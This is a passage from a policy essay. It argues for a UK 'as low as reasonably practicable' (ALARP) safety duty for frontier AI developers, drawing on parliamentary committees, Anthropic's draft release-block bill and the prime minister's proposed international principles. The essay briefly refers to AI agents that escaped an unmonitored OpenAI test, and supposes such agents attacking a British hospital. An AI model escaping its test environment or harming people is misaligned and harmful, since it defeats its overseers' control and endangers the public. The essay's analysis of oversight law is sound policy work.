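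None of these duties sets an acceptable level of risk. The definition of catastrophe that OpenAI uses to comply with California's law covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't limit how likely such an incident may be. A developer could publish a framework that accepted a 5% annual chance of one. The public would then at least know the limit, but the developer could keep the risk at 4% and satisfy an auditor who checked only whether it had followed its framework.

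In October 2026, Anthropic confirmed that it had drafted a federal bill under which the Commerce Department could ask a judge to block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, credits the company with proposing a test that a court could enforce, but warns that regulated companies tend to set standards they can meet. Anthropic had not published the full draft as of 23 October, and much will depend on the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent".

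A 1% chance of killing 5,000 people has the same expected death toll as the certain death of 50, but a judge might not call the 1% risk imminent. HSE's 50-death criterion avoids this difficulty because it sets a frequency. As Neely notes, a threshold for blocking a release leaves smaller harms to other laws without implying that they are acceptable. If the department had to prove its case, the bill would also shift the burden of proof away from the company, where ALARP places it, even though the company has nearly all the evidence.

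### What British politicians want

The Commons committee identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules, starting with the lack of definitions for acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Other gaps include the lack of any power to halt a release and too little control over training and internal use. The AI Security Institute can't fill these gaps because it isn't a regulator. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

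The committee proposes a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. It doesn't think this would be enough alone, so it would add digital rights, specific rules for known risks, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had already called for an AI bill and a new regulator. Its 20 recommendations would require due diligence from developers as well as deployers, and the government had two months to answer (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

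Ministers have preferred to regulate AI where people use it, an approach that a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* applies to the "vast majority" of systems. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a committee that developers are also subject to data protection, human rights and equality law, according to a UK Parliament transcript. None of these laws would have required OpenAI to monitor the test from which its agents escaped. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far new rules should go and which risks they should cover.

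On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact": people should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) contains no new legal duty on developers and no level of acceptable risk. In an exchange published by the committee's chair (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*), Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the companies. Byrne replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator published about its safety work. An expert who needs the company's permission to publish can check its reasoning but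 may not be able to tell anyone the result.

### What an ALARP duty would add

Without a limit, a duty to prevent harm would make a developer liable for every injury its model contributed to, however much it had spent on safeguards. Fraser and Bello y Villarino found this problem in the phrase "as far as possible". Adding "so far as is reasonably practicable" would limit the duty, and courts have been interpreting that phrase for more than 70 years.

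ALARP would require a developer to justify the precautions it chose not to take, whereas the American laws require it to publish what it does. If a regulator asked why it had left a test unmonitored, the developer would need an estimate of the costs and benefits of monitoring. The duty would cover training and internal tests, and it would apply to 1,000 scattered deaths from bad advice as well as to an accident that killed 50 people at once. When a competitor found a better safeguard, the developer would have to reconsider its own.

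Some of this duty may exist already. Section 3 of the 1974 Act requires every employer to run its business so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, it doesn't expose people outside its workforce to health and safety risks. A developer that trains models in London is an employer running a business, so a prosecutor could argue that section 3 covers a dangerous training run. But HSE describes its role in AI more narrowly, as covering AI at work and in work machinery, and a court might hesitate to extend a 1974 statute to model training. A specific duty would be safer than relying on section 3, which might not be tested in court until after a disaster.

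ALARP alone wouldn't fill the first gap on the committee's list. Parliament or ministers would still have to set a tolerability limit and give somebody the power to refuse, as the nuclear and offshore regimes do.

### The case against it

One objection is that no regulator could judge the cases developers write. The Joint Committee on Human Rights discusses regulators' resources and technical expertise among the problems with existing protections, and the business committee warns that the government must keep renewing its skills at the frontier. The burden of proof helps a little, since a regulator can reject a case with a gap in it without calculating the right answer, but the regulator still has to be able to spot the gap.

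Britain is better placed here than most countries. The AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 models, and its findings have led companies to change some of them before release. The latest budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting public services. Turning the institute into a regulator might make companies less willing to share information informally, although a legal right of access would matter more than their goodwill. A separate regulator could also use the institute's tests without disrupting its research relationships.

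Jurisdiction is harder to fix. Most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, where a British inspector cannot stop a training run. The 1974 Act places duties on importers of foreign machines, and Parliament could do the same for whoever supplies a foreign model in Britain. Those duties would cover the factory's assistant, but not agents that escape from a test in California and attack a British hospital. If the conditions were too demanding, a developer might also withhold its best models from Britain, as Reynolds fears. Models that anyone can download are harder still to regulate, because the factory could install one without a British supplier, and then only the factory would owe a duty.

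The third complaint is that vague duties favour large firms, which can afford lawyers to argue about gross disproportion. A £2 million safety case would take 0.4% of annual revenue for a company earning £500 million, and 40% for one earning £5 million. Large firms also tend to write the standards that later count as good practice. A revenue threshold like New York's would exempt small developers from the frontier duty, but not the small software firm that sells the factory its assistant. That firm needs plainer guidance from HSE, such as that an assistant must quote the approved manual whenever someone asks how to isolate a machine.
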